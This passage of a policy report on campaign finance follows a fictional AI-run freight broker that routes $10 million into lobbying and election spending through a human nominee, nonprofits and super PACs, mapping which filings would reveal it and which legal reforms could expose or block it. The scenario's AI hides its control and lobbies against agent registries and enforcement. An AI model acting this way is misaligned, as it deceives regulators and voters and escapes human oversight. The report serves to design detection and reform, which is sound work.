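The same difficulty arises if the nominee also owns the company, with a valid certificate for every share, and receives the dividends. A form that lists the nominee as the 100% owner is true, but it does not reveal that the nominee has never chosen a price, a contractor or a political cause.

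### Other records of control

New York's own LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It borrows federal definitions, so the federal exemption removed most of the companies the state had meant to cover. The legislature passed a bill to cover them again, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. So the state began by collecting owners' names only from LLCs formed outside the United States. Pellworth would not have to file even if it opened an office in the state.

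Delaware collects very little information about LLCs. An ordinary LLC's public certificate must name the company and its registered agent, the local firm that accepts its legal papers, but it need not name an owner or manager. Each LLC must give the agent a human contact, but that person may do no more than answer letters.

The IRS has a stricter requirement when a company applies for a tax number. The company must name a "responsible party", a human being with the practical ability to direct the company and its money, and the IRS does not accept nominees. Pellworth's nominee can sign cheques but has never decided anything, so naming the nominee may be inaccurate, yet the company has nobody better to name. The form is confidential and has no box for this situation. Banks separately ask their business customers who owns and controls them.

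Britain's register is public, free and much more searchable. It lists a company's directors and its "people with significant control", who include anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes or who actually exercises significant influence. New directors have had to prove their identity since 18 November 2025, and existing directors had a year from that date to do the same. These checks make it much harder to invent a director or use a stranger's name.

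Britain's identity checks do not test whether a director makes any of the company's decisions. If Pellworth were British, its nominee would pass with a passport and a photograph. However, an investigator could click on the nominee's name and see every other British company where that person was a director, which is a good way to find one nominee fronting for many companies.

A British company can also declare that no person or registrable company has significant control over it. An AI-controlled company with many small owners could truthfully make this declaration, and anyone could search for it. But many ordinary firms with scattered shareholders make the same declaration, so the search would only identify companies to investigate further.

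The few records that reveal software management come from companies that want to be open about it. A Wyoming DAO must include "DAO" or a similar label in its name and identify the smart contracts that manage it. Delaware's draft would require "AIC" in the name. Laws that require labels on AI-generated political advertisements cover how the advertisement was made and don't require disclosure of who decided to buy it.

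### Pellworth's $10 million, filing by filing

The table follows all of Pellworth's political money, assuming that it spends everything in 2026 and that each organisation files on time.

| Where the money goes | When filings appear | What an investigator sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying firm, $600,000 | Registration within 45 days, then reports on 20 April, 20 July, 20 October and 20 January 2027 | Pellworth, the firm, its lobbyists, the bill and the fees | What Pellworth asked for and who instructs the firm |
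| Freight Brokers' Council, $1.4 million | Lobbying reports on the same four dates; tax return by November 2027 | The Council's total lobbying, with Pellworth listed as a member or affiliate | How much Pellworth paid and what it drafted |
| Its own advertising, $1 million | FEC reports within 48 hours, or 24 hours near the election; station files during the campaign | Pellworth, the target, the amount and probably the nominee's name | Who chose the target |
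| Keep Freight Moving (super PAC), $3 million | By 22 October for gifts made up to 14 October; by 3 December for later ones | Pellworth's name and address, with the date and amount | Who decided to give |
| Open Roads Alliance (issue advertising), $2 million | FEC report within about a day of a large broadcast purchase; tax return by November 2027 | The Alliance, its officers and perhaps an unnamed gift of $2 million | Pellworth |
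| Commerce Forward (funds a super PAC), $2 million | The super PAC's reports before or soon after the election; tax return by November 2027 | Commerce Forward's gift to the Heartland Voters Fund | Pellworth |

Pellworth paid its lobbying firm $120,000 in the first quarter, $180,000 in each of the next two and $120,000 in the last. On election day, an investigator could connect Pellworth to at most $4.48 million: $1 million of its own advertising, the $3 million super PAC gift and $480,000 in lobbying fees from the first three quarters. If Pellworth made the whole super PAC gift after 14 October, only the advertising and the fees, a total of $1.48 million, would be public by election day. The last lobbying report, in January, would raise the $4.48 million to $4.6 million. Another $1.4 million went to an association that Pellworth visibly belongs to, though no filing gives the amount. The remaining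 $4 million has no public link to Pellworth.

A subpoena to the two nonprofits would reveal the link, but an investigator would first need a reason to send one.

### Comparing the filings

Each of Pellworth's filings looks ordinary on its own, as would those of most AI-controlled companies. Comparing filings held by different agencies is more likely to reveal warning signs.

The best-known sign is a large gift from a new company, such as Global Energy Producers. In 2012 two companies, Specialty Investment Group and Kingston Pike Development, gave to a super PAC within weeks of being formed. Press reports pointed to a board member of the conservative group FreedomWorks as the source, according to Truthout's *Federal Election Commission May Limit LLC Gifts to Super PACs*. The FEC took years to respond to the complaints and then dropped them.

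High political spending by a company with few employees is a sign more specific to AI. A freight broker with one employee and a $10 million political budget would be strange today. Freight brokers need a federal licence, and a reporter could call the phone number or visit the address in the licensing records. But this sign will probably get weaker as ordinary businesses use AI to operate with fewer people.

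A shared address may not mean that two companies are connected. One building in Wilmington has been the registered address of more than 250,000 companies, because a large registered agent has its office there. Two companies that share such an agent probably have nothing else in common. Two that share a small mailbox shop, a formation date and a client are more worth investigating, like the pair that the Leading the Future super PACs pay. The most useful match for finding a group of AI-controlled companies might be a shared signatory.

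The issues listed on a lobbying report can also suggest that an AI controls the company. Diesel taxes are an ordinary issue for a freight company like Pellworth. If its reports also listed a registry of AI agents, checks on company ownership and the budget of an enforcement agency, a careful reader might ask what these have to do with freight. Pellworth could avoid that question if the Council lobbied on them instead.

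Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one in 1,000 companies that spend money on politics is AI-controlled, and that a certain sign appears in 60% of those companies and 2% of the others. A company with that sign has only about a 3% chance of being AI-controlled, because ordinary companies are much more common. A second, equally informative sign raises the chance to 47%, and a third raises it to 96%.

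Those figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the signs are independent, which they often are not. A new company is likely to have few staff, a rented mailbox and no website because it is new, so the three signs together may be little stronger as evidence than one. A new LLC set up to hold a family's investments would show all of them too. The signs justify asking a company questions, but they are too weak to support an accusation.

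Of all these comparisons, only the ones involving Pellworth's tiny staff and its odd list of issues would be likely to pick it out.

### Who enforces the rules

As of 7 December 2026, the FEC had lacked a quorum for 19 months. It needs four commissioners to make important decisions and had two, both Democrats. The Senate was expected to confirm two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, that evening (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). A Senate committee had approved them along party lines six days earlier (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*).

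Without a quorum, the FEC could not investigate, complete audits, issue fines, write rules or give formal advice, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Staff still published reports and asked about missing information. An investigator could still have found Pellworth's name during the midterms, but the agency could not have acted on a complaint about Pellworth.

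Greenwood reports that the backlog has passed 300 cases, and that about a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The agency estimates that it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 financial year.

The commission's chair, Shana Broussard, wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) that it should ideally have six members, "but we'll take four". Four commissioners must agree to open an investigation or penalise a violation, according to Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, so with only four members a single objection would block either. The commission often split along party lines even when it was full, and commissioners could easily disagree in a case about whether an AI can "participate" in a company's decisions.

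People can go to court if the FEC doesn't act on their complaint, but the process is slow. They must first sue the agency for failing to act, as the Democratic group Senate Majority PAC has done. The FEC replied in April with a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). If a judge rules against the agency and it still does nothing, they can sue the spender directly.

The US Attorney's Office in Washington has enough staff to pursue late lobbying reports but seems to do little else to enforce the Lobbying Disclosure Act. It has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and can call on prosecutors when needed. According to GAO, the office received 12,391 referrals about missing reports from 2016 to 2025, and about 46% of the lobbyists had filed by December 2025. The office reported no civil or criminal action under the Act in 2025, though officials told GAO that their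 resources were adequate.

GAO's annual audit checks reports that lobbyists have filed. Compliance in those reports looks good, as lobbyists could document their income or expenses for about 94% of them and the names of everyone who lobbied for 80%. But GAO has no duty to look for people who should have registered and never did, so an AI that wrote to Congress without a registered lobbyist would fall outside the audit.

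Enforcement against undeclared foreign agents has also narrowed. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act only for conduct similar to traditional espionage by foreign governments. A private company abroad that lobbied through an AI would be a low priority under that policy.

The Justice Department can still prosecute bribery and straw donations without waiting for the FEC, as it did with FirstEnergy and FTX. But Pellworth has not bribed anyone or given money in someone else's name. Its most doubtful statement may be the name on its application for a tax number. That application is confidential, and the IRS would have little reason to re-examine it.

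## Which changes in the law would expose or block such spending?

Better disclosure rules could reveal most of an AI-controlled company's election spending, but they would not show that an AI controlled the spending. Showing that would require a new rule that companies disclose who makes their spending decisions. A law that bars all companies from election spending would stop an AI-controlled company without anyone having to identify it as one. Montana and Hawaii passed such laws in 2026, but courts will probably strike both down.

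The table compares the proposals by whether they would expose or block spending by Pellworth Freight (the fictional broker run by an AI behind a nominee), how much they would burden lawful speakers, and whether they would survive in court. The entries in the court column are judgements, because no court has ruled on AI-controlled companies.

| Change in the law | Effect on Pellworth | Cost to lawful speakers | In court |
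|---|---|---|---|
| Original-source disclosure | Reveals most of the money but not the AI | Large donors lose privacy | Probably survives |
| Sworn statement of who decides | Reveals the AI if the nominee tells the truth or gets caught | A form, plus doubt for firms that rely heavily on AI | Probably survives |
| Accountable human and agent registry | Raises the price of a nominee | Paperwork for any business that uses AI agents | Probably survives |
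| Ban on AI-directed spending | Stops only a company that admits to AI control | Investigations of human-run firms | Probably fails for independent expenditures |
| Corporate-powers law | Stops its election spending but not its lobbying | Most companies and nonprofits lose their voice in elections | Probably fails |
| Stronger ban on federal contractors | Nothing, unless it wins a federal contract | Limited to contractors | Fair chance |

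### Naming the original source

*Original-source disclosure* requires political spenders to name whoever first earned the money, not only the last group that passed it on. Arizona voters adopted the best-known version, Proposition 211, in November 2022 with about 72% in favour.

The Arizona rule applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on campaign advertising in a statewide race, or $25,000 in a smaller one. They must name everyone who supplied more than $5,000 of the original money, meaning an individual's own money or a company's business income. If a nonprofit passed the money on, it must disclose who gave it the money, and so must each earlier donor, back to whoever earned it. The group's report also lists the intermediaries, and its advertisements name the three largest original donors. Before using a gift for campaign advertising, the group must tell the donor, who has 21 days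 to opt out.

Suppose Congress applied Arizona's rule to federal elections. The fictional Open Roads Alliance would have to name Pellworth as the source of $2 million. Arizona's definition covers advertisements that name a candidate close to an election, so it would include the group's October advertisement about Senator Dunmore even though that advertisement doesn't urge a vote. The Heartland Voters Fund, a super PAC, would have to trace its gift from the nonprofit Commerce Forward back to Pellworth, which supplied about $830,000 of it. Filings now connect Pellworth to $4.6 million of its $10 million political budget, and the new rule would raise that to about $7.4 million. Filings still wouldn't connect Pellworth to the $1.4 million it paid its trade association or to the part of Commerce Forward's money that never reached an election.

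The money would be traced no further than Pellworth, because it earned the money by arranging freight. Arizona's form has no question about who or what decided to give the money.

The federal DISCLOSE Act would do something similar for congressional and presidential races. Recent versions would require a company, union or nonprofit that spends more than $10,000 on elections to report it within 24 hours and name donors of $10,000 or more, including those who gave through another group. A company would also have to list its beneficial owners, so Pellworth would name some humans who had no part in the decision to spend. The House passed the first version in 2010, but it fell one vote short of overcoming a Senate filibuster. In 2022 a later version got 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

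### What the Constitution allows, and the case for donor privacy

*Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed corporate election spending, is also the strongest precedent for disclosure. Eight of the nine justices upheld the federal rules on naming who pays for an advertisement. Disclosure rules face "exacting scrutiny", which requires the government to show a substantial relation between the rule and an important interest. This is a milder test than the strict scrutiny that applies to spending limits. The Court accepted voters' interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate as important enough. A group can win an exemption if it shows that its donors would probably face threats, harassment or reprisals.

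In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court made the test harder to pass. California required charities to give the names of their large donors to its attorney general in confidence. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state rarely used the names to start an investigation, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The Court struck the rule down 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to the problem it addresses, but does not have to be the least restrictive rule possible.

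Together, the two rulings favour a rule aimed at groups that buy election advertising. Requiring every nonprofit to report its donors, in case one of them is a front for an AI, would be much more like California's requirement.

Lower courts have mostly upheld original-source rules. In 2024, an Arizona appeals court rejected a challenge to Proposition 211 under the state constitution, and a federal judge dismissed a separate challenge. The challengers took both cases to higher courts. A federal appeals court also refused that year to block an Alaska law that makes large donors to independent groups name the "true source" of their money. But in 2023 another federal appeals court ruled for a Wyoming gun-rights group, partly because the state's law didn't make clear which donors the group had to name.

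The argument for donor privacy goes back to 1958, when the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced violence. Donors to unpopular causes today are rarely in that much danger, but they can lose customers or careers. In 2014, Brendan Eich resigned as chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, after an outcry over $1,000 he had given to a campaign against same-sex marriage. Some donors will stop giving rather than take the risk, and small groups with a few large donors would suffer most. Defenders of anonymity add that voters should judge an argument on its merits, whoever paid for it.

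Nobody can fire or assault an AI, so this argument doesn't fit Pellworth well. But a law can't protect only human donors unless officials find out which donors are human. A high disclosure threshold seems better. Arizona's $5,000 threshold would have kept Eich's name private, and the state also exempts donors who show that they or their families would face a serious risk of physical harm. The privacy argument is much weaker for a company that gives $2 million.

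### A sworn statement of who decides

To expose an AI's role in political spending, the law would have to require companies to disclose it. The federal rule on foreign nationals could serve as a model, since it already covers who takes part in a company's spending decisions. Some versions of the DISCLOSE Act would have required a chief executive to swear, before the company spent money on an election, that no foreign national had taken part in the decision.

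A control statement would instead require that a human did take part. Before a company spent more than, say, $10,000 on an election, a named person would have to swear that they had considered the payment on its merits, could have refused it and could explain the reasons for it. The form could also ask how many of an AI system's recommendations that person had rejected in the past year, and Pellworth's nominee would have to report that they had rejected none.

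The nominee could tell the truth or refuse to sign. If the nominee refused, Pellworth couldn't lawfully spend the money. If the nominee lied, the lie would be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors wouldn't need to prove a bribe or a straw donation, and a nominee facing prison would have a good reason to describe how Pellworth works. The FirstEnergy and FTX cases both depended on people who talked to prosecutors.

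The statement would work less well on a firm whose real officers approve whatever the system recommends. They could swear, perhaps sincerely, that they had considered each payment and were free to refuse it. A prosecutor would have to prove that they had not really considered the payments, which is hard because executives have always approved plans they barely read.

Most lawful speakers would only have to file one form. The burden would be greater for human-run companies that use AI to plan their campaigns, because they would have to decide how much human involvement makes a payment a human decision. A clear safe harbour would help, such as a rule that counts any payment a person chose from a list of real alternatives.

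Courts would probably treat a control statement as disclosure, and it would tell voters something relevant about who is speaking. The rule is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covers only companies that spend on elections and requires them to state who actually controls them. Laws that infer control from ownership have fared badly in court. Minnesota barred election spending by companies with as little as 1% foreign ownership, and a federal judge blocked that law in 2023. Maine's voters barred such spending by companies in which foreign governments held at least 5%. *Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's Decision* (Erikson, 2026), published by a group that supports the Maine law, reports that a federal judge permanently blocked important parts of it in autumn 2026. A 5% shareholder may have no influence over a company's politics, so such a rule also bars spending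 by companies that foreigners don't control.

Congress could add the same question to lobbying registrations, which already ask about foreign owners. This would cover Pellworth's $2 million of lobbying, which original-source disclosure for elections would not cover. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory lobbying disclosure in 1954, so this extension may be the most likely to survive a court challenge.

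### An accountable human and a registry of agents

According to Markovic, Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre think every company that operates in a jurisdiction should have to name a human who really controls it and answers for its actions, whether or not it spends money on politics. They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read, which would help investigators read a company's logs.

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* notes that corporations already need human managers. But a nominee with no real control can satisfy that rule. Hoel and Aguirre's version would also require the manager to have real control, so that there would be a person who could go to prison.

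They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Suppose someone would accept a 1-in-20 chance of prison each year for a salary of $200,000. Hiring that person would cost Pellworth 2% of its political budget. Increasing the risk of prosecution or making the person liable for the company's debts would raise the price, but some people would still take the job because they needed the money or didn't understand the risk.

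Regulators could make the role harder to fake by limiting how many companies one person may answer for. They could also test whether that person controls the company, for example by asking them to halt its purchases while an inspector watches. A nominee without the passwords would fail this test, but one who had them and never used them would pass, so inspectors would also need to look at past decisions.

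The proposed registry of AI agents would work only if somebody checked it, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without telling anyone. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut unaccountable companies off from banks, which would give banks a reason to check. The certificate that Arbel and colleagues propose would give business partners a reason to check too. A television station would want to see the certificate before selling airtime, because without it the contract would not count as the company's act. But the certificate would identify a human owner, who may not know about the advertisement.

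California's AB 316, a narrower rule now in force, prevents a company sued over harm from arguing in its defense that its AI acted on its own. This helps people injured by an AI-run company, but a lawful political advertisement rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

A registry or an accountable-human rule for all businesses would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because it regulates how companies operate and doesn't single out speech. It would also reach far more people than a rule about political money. For example, every shop that lets an AI agent reorder stock might have to register the agent. Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far a state could impose such a rule on companies formed elsewhere.

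### A ban on AI-directed spending

A legislature could forbid political spending that an AI directs. The ban would stop such spending by a company openly run by AI, such as one formed under Delaware's draft statute, but Pellworth would continue by having its nominee approve each payment. The ban would affect Pellworth only if combined with a control statement, and most of the effect would come from the statement.

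The ban would also be hard to defend in court. *How to Win Elections and Influence Politicians* (Furst Johnson and Pardue, 2026) describes preventing corruption as the one consistent theme in the Supreme Court's campaign finance cases since 1976. The Court has held that independent expenditures do not cause corruption.

ECGI's *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You* suggests that almost fully autonomous businesses might have a legal status that allows them to be sued and to buy insurance, with no other rights. A company with that status couldn't complain of losing speech rights, because it would never have had them. But Pellworth already has those rights as an ordinary LLC. The proposal would work only for new kinds of company that chose to register as autonomous, and few would if an LLC offered more rights.

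### Montana's Initiative 194

Montana's voters voted instead to limit companies' legal powers. On 3 November 2026 they approved Initiative 194, also called the Montana Plan, by 65% to 34%, in a state that Donald Trump had won by nearly 20 points, according to Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026). The initiative takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes.

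The initiative is a *corporate-powers law*, which defines companies as lacking the power to spend on elections. Corporations, trade associations, nonprofits and other "artificial persons" that do business or hold property in Montana lose the power to spend money for or against a candidate or ballot measure. *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that an organisation that breaks the rule forfeits the privileges of doing business in the state, including limited liability.

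The measure exempts individuals and news and editorial content. It also exempts political action committees, because their purpose is to spend on elections, but companies may no longer fund them. A wealthy person can still give to a super PAC. The measure is meant to stop donors from hiding their names by giving through a nonprofit.

Montana has barred corporate election spending before. In 1912, after mining magnates had bribed legislators, 76% of voters backed a ban. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 because it conflicted with *Citizens United*.

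Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, who devised the new theory, thinks it avoids the conflict. In *Testimony Presented Before the Minnesota House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee*, Moore (2026) argues that courts have only asked whether a corporation has a *right* to spend on politics, not whether a state must give it the *power* to do so. People are born with the power to speak and spend, but a corporation can do only what the law that creates it allows, as Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1819 when he called it a "mere creature of law".

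Since the nineteenth century, states have let corporations do almost anything lawful, so the question of whether they have the power to spend on elections never came up. Moore argues that if a state withholds that power, such spending is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the company's powers and void. A constitutional right to spend would not supply the missing power, he argues, just as a constitutional right to fly would not enable anyone to fly.

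Moore's best evidence is a footnote by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Citizens United*. Scalia wrote that a common-law rule against corporate political spending would not show whether the government could suppress spending that a company's charter authorised. Moore infers that a state may treat spending the charter does not authorise as void. He also wants these laws to include a "nonrevival" clause, so that the old, broader powers do not return if a court strikes down the new definition.

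Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, told Osmonbekov that states can't escape the First Amendment by calling political spending a power. He thinks states may set rules for corporations but may not require them to give up constitutional protections in return for the benefits of incorporation.

Smith's argument is probably stronger. If a state could remove any right by withholding the matching power, it could create companies that lack the power to criticise the governor or publish books about religion. Moore would have to explain why the theory stops at elections. A court may also notice that the new law and the 1912 law forbid much the same spending. The theory is weaker still for a company like Pellworth, which got its powers from Delaware, because Montana can only set the terms on which Pellworth does business there. Federal election law also overrides state rules on financing congressional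 races.

Several nonprofits and the state Republican Party sued in federal court to overturn the Montana initiative at 11:15 p.m. on election day, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the vote (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The plaintiffs also call the initiative's terms too vague to follow. The party isn't a corporation, but it joined because companies pay for much of the independent spending that helps it (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*).

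Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, will not defend the measure because he thinks it infringes free speech (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). The group behind the initiative has asked to defend it instead (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Even if the judge agrees, the group might be unable to appeal a defeat, because in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure had no standing to appeal when state officials refused to. Moore can imagine the case reaching the Supreme Court, but the theory could lose in Montana and never get there.

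### Hawaii's Act 11

Hawaii passed its law first. Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by a group that supports the law, reports that companies, partnerships and nonprofits will then have no power to spend money or anything else of value on candidate elections or ballot measures. Companies from other states will also lose that power if they do business in Hawaii. The law exempts genuine news and commentary.

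The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued in June. The US Chamber of Commerce sued in September, arguing that the state can't silence businesses, nonprofits and trade associations (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026)). Judge Leslie Kobayashi, who has both cases, heard arguments in the first on 13 October. She cancelled a November hearing in the second, saying she would decide from the written briefs. She had not ruled in either case by mid-November.

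The sides don't follow party lines, as Honolulu Civil Beat's *Lines Being Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026) observes. The national ACLU, a civil liberties group with many liberal members, sided with the challengers. One member resigned over it and explained why in *The ACLU Didn’t Need To Join This Fight* (Silvert, 2026). On the other side, CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution* argues that the safeguards the Court counted on in 2010 have failed. Half of Pellworth's election money never appears under its name, so CREW may be right, but its argument supports disclosure at least as much as a ban.

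Hawaii's attorney general has defended Act 11 so far, but her term ends on 7 December. Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urges state senators to ask the governor's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on the act.

### What a corporate-powers law would stop

If these laws survived, they would bind Pellworth whoever ran it. Officials would need to show only that a company spent money on an election. They wouldn't have to decide whether the nominee makes decisions or whether software can take part in one, so they would avoid the hardest problem of proof that every rule about AI control faces.

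Suppose Senator Dunmore represented Montana, Pellworth did business there, and courts upheld the law for federal races. Pellworth could no longer spend $1 million on its own advertisements or give $3 million to the super PAC. Commerce Forward couldn't fund a super PAC either. The Open Roads Alliance might still argue that an advertisement about paperwork is not for or against anyone.

Lobbying would not be affected. Pellworth could move its whole $8 million election budget into lobbying, where it now spends $2 million, and hire lobbyists in every state that matters to it. It would lose the power to frighten a senator with advertisements, but for a company that mostly wants small changes to obscure bills, lobbying might even be a better use of the money.

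Individuals could also still donate. Pellworth's owners, for example, could donate their dividends. If they chose the candidates themselves, humans would again control the spending. If they gave Pellworth's money on its AI's instructions, they could be straw donors, but investigators would have to find the instructions. A super PAC that raised company money in other states might be able to spend it in Montana, because political committees are exempt.

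The law would heavily restrict lawful speakers. An incorporated bookshop couldn't print leaflets against a ballot measure that would close its street, though its owner could pay for them personally. Environmental groups, gun-rights groups and chambers of commerce would have to raise election money from individuals through separate committees. Nearly all the organisations it would restrict are run by people, so the law is a very broad response to AI control of companies, although its supporters have other reasons for wanting it.

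### Federal contractors and the wider reform agenda

In *The Politics of AI*, Bob Bauer (2026), a former White House counsel, proposes the narrower step of strengthening the federal restrictions on political spending by government contractors, which include the big AI developers. The restrictions date from 1940, but Bauer calls them a prohibition "largely in name only". They add little for corporations, which already can't give to candidates, and a contractor may still set up its own PAC. Bauer thinks the Supreme Court would probably uphold a stronger law if Congress wrote it carefully, because the aim is to keep politics out of government contracts.

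The courts do give Congress more room to restrict contractors' political gifts. In 2015, the full federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the ban on contractors' gifts to candidates and parties. But the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on party spending has led some lawyers to doubt that the ban on gifts to super PACs would be upheld, so Bauer's optimism may not be justified for every part of a stronger law.

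Bauer's plan addresses companies that people direct. It wouldn't affect Pellworth, which has no federal contract, but it could affect a large AI-controlled company that wanted to sell to the government. Contracting officers already ask bidders who owns them, and they could also require a control statement with each bid.

The usual way around the contractor ban is for executives to give their own money. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* reported in 2025 that senior employees of Anthropic, a contractor, were expected to fund a political network that the company couldn't fund. An AI-controlled company has no wealthy executives to do this, so a contractor ban might constrain it more than it constrains human-run competitors.

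Campaign Legal Center recommends stronger transparency rules, better enforcement of the requirement that outside spending be independent of candidates, and ultimately an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. Stronger transparency rules would expose much of Pellworth's hidden money. Better enforcement would matter only if Pellworth's lobbyists passed information between the company and a campaign. Ending the legal framework would stop Pellworth's election spending, but that would require a different Supreme Court majority or a constitutional amendment.

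Brennan Center's *Nine Solutions for Political Corruption* (2026) calls for a constitutional amendment that would restore limits on campaign money. Move to Amend's *The New Political Kingmakers* goes further and proposes an amendment that would give constitutional rights to natural persons only. Pellworth could then no longer use the First Amendment to fight a ban on its spending, and neither could an incorporated newspaper or civil rights group. No court could strike down a ratified amendment, but adopting one takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 states.

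### Britain and the European Union

Britain allows company donations but limits what the money can do. A party may accept more than £500 only from a permissible donor, such as a company that is registered and does business in Britain. A British Pellworth would qualify because it actually arranges freight. With its shareholders' approval, it could give a party millions, and the party would publicly report the gift under the company's name.

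In February 2026 the government introduced a bill to tighten the definition, with tests based on who controls a company and what it earns in Britain. Those tests would catch a foreign-funded shell company. Pellworth would pass if its owners were British, because the bill was drafted to address foreign control, not software.

Britain's other rules would constrain Pellworth more. Political advertising on television and radio is illegal, and an outside group may spend less than £1 million across the country in a general election campaign. These limits apply to both human-run and AI-run companies, but the First Amendment would prohibit them in the United States. Britain's lobbying rules are weaker. Its statutory register covers outside lobbyists who contact ministers and the most senior civil servants, so a company that lobbies for itself doesn't have to join.

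The European Union's lobbying register is better suited to AI than the American one. The US definition of a lobbyist depends on an individual who makes contacts and spends enough time on them. The EU definition is based on activities, including writing position papers, drafting amendments, running campaigns and attending meetings, so an AI's work would count even if no human lobbyist were involved. Companies must register to meet commissioners and senior officials, so they can't easily ignore the requirement.

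A registered company estimates what it spends on lobbying and names the person legally responsible for it, who in Pellworth's case would be the nominee. The EU's rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, go a little further on control by requiring an advertisement's notice to identify the sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. But an "entity" in those rules is a person or an organisation, so the notice for a Pellworth advertisement could be complete and accurate without mentioning the AI.
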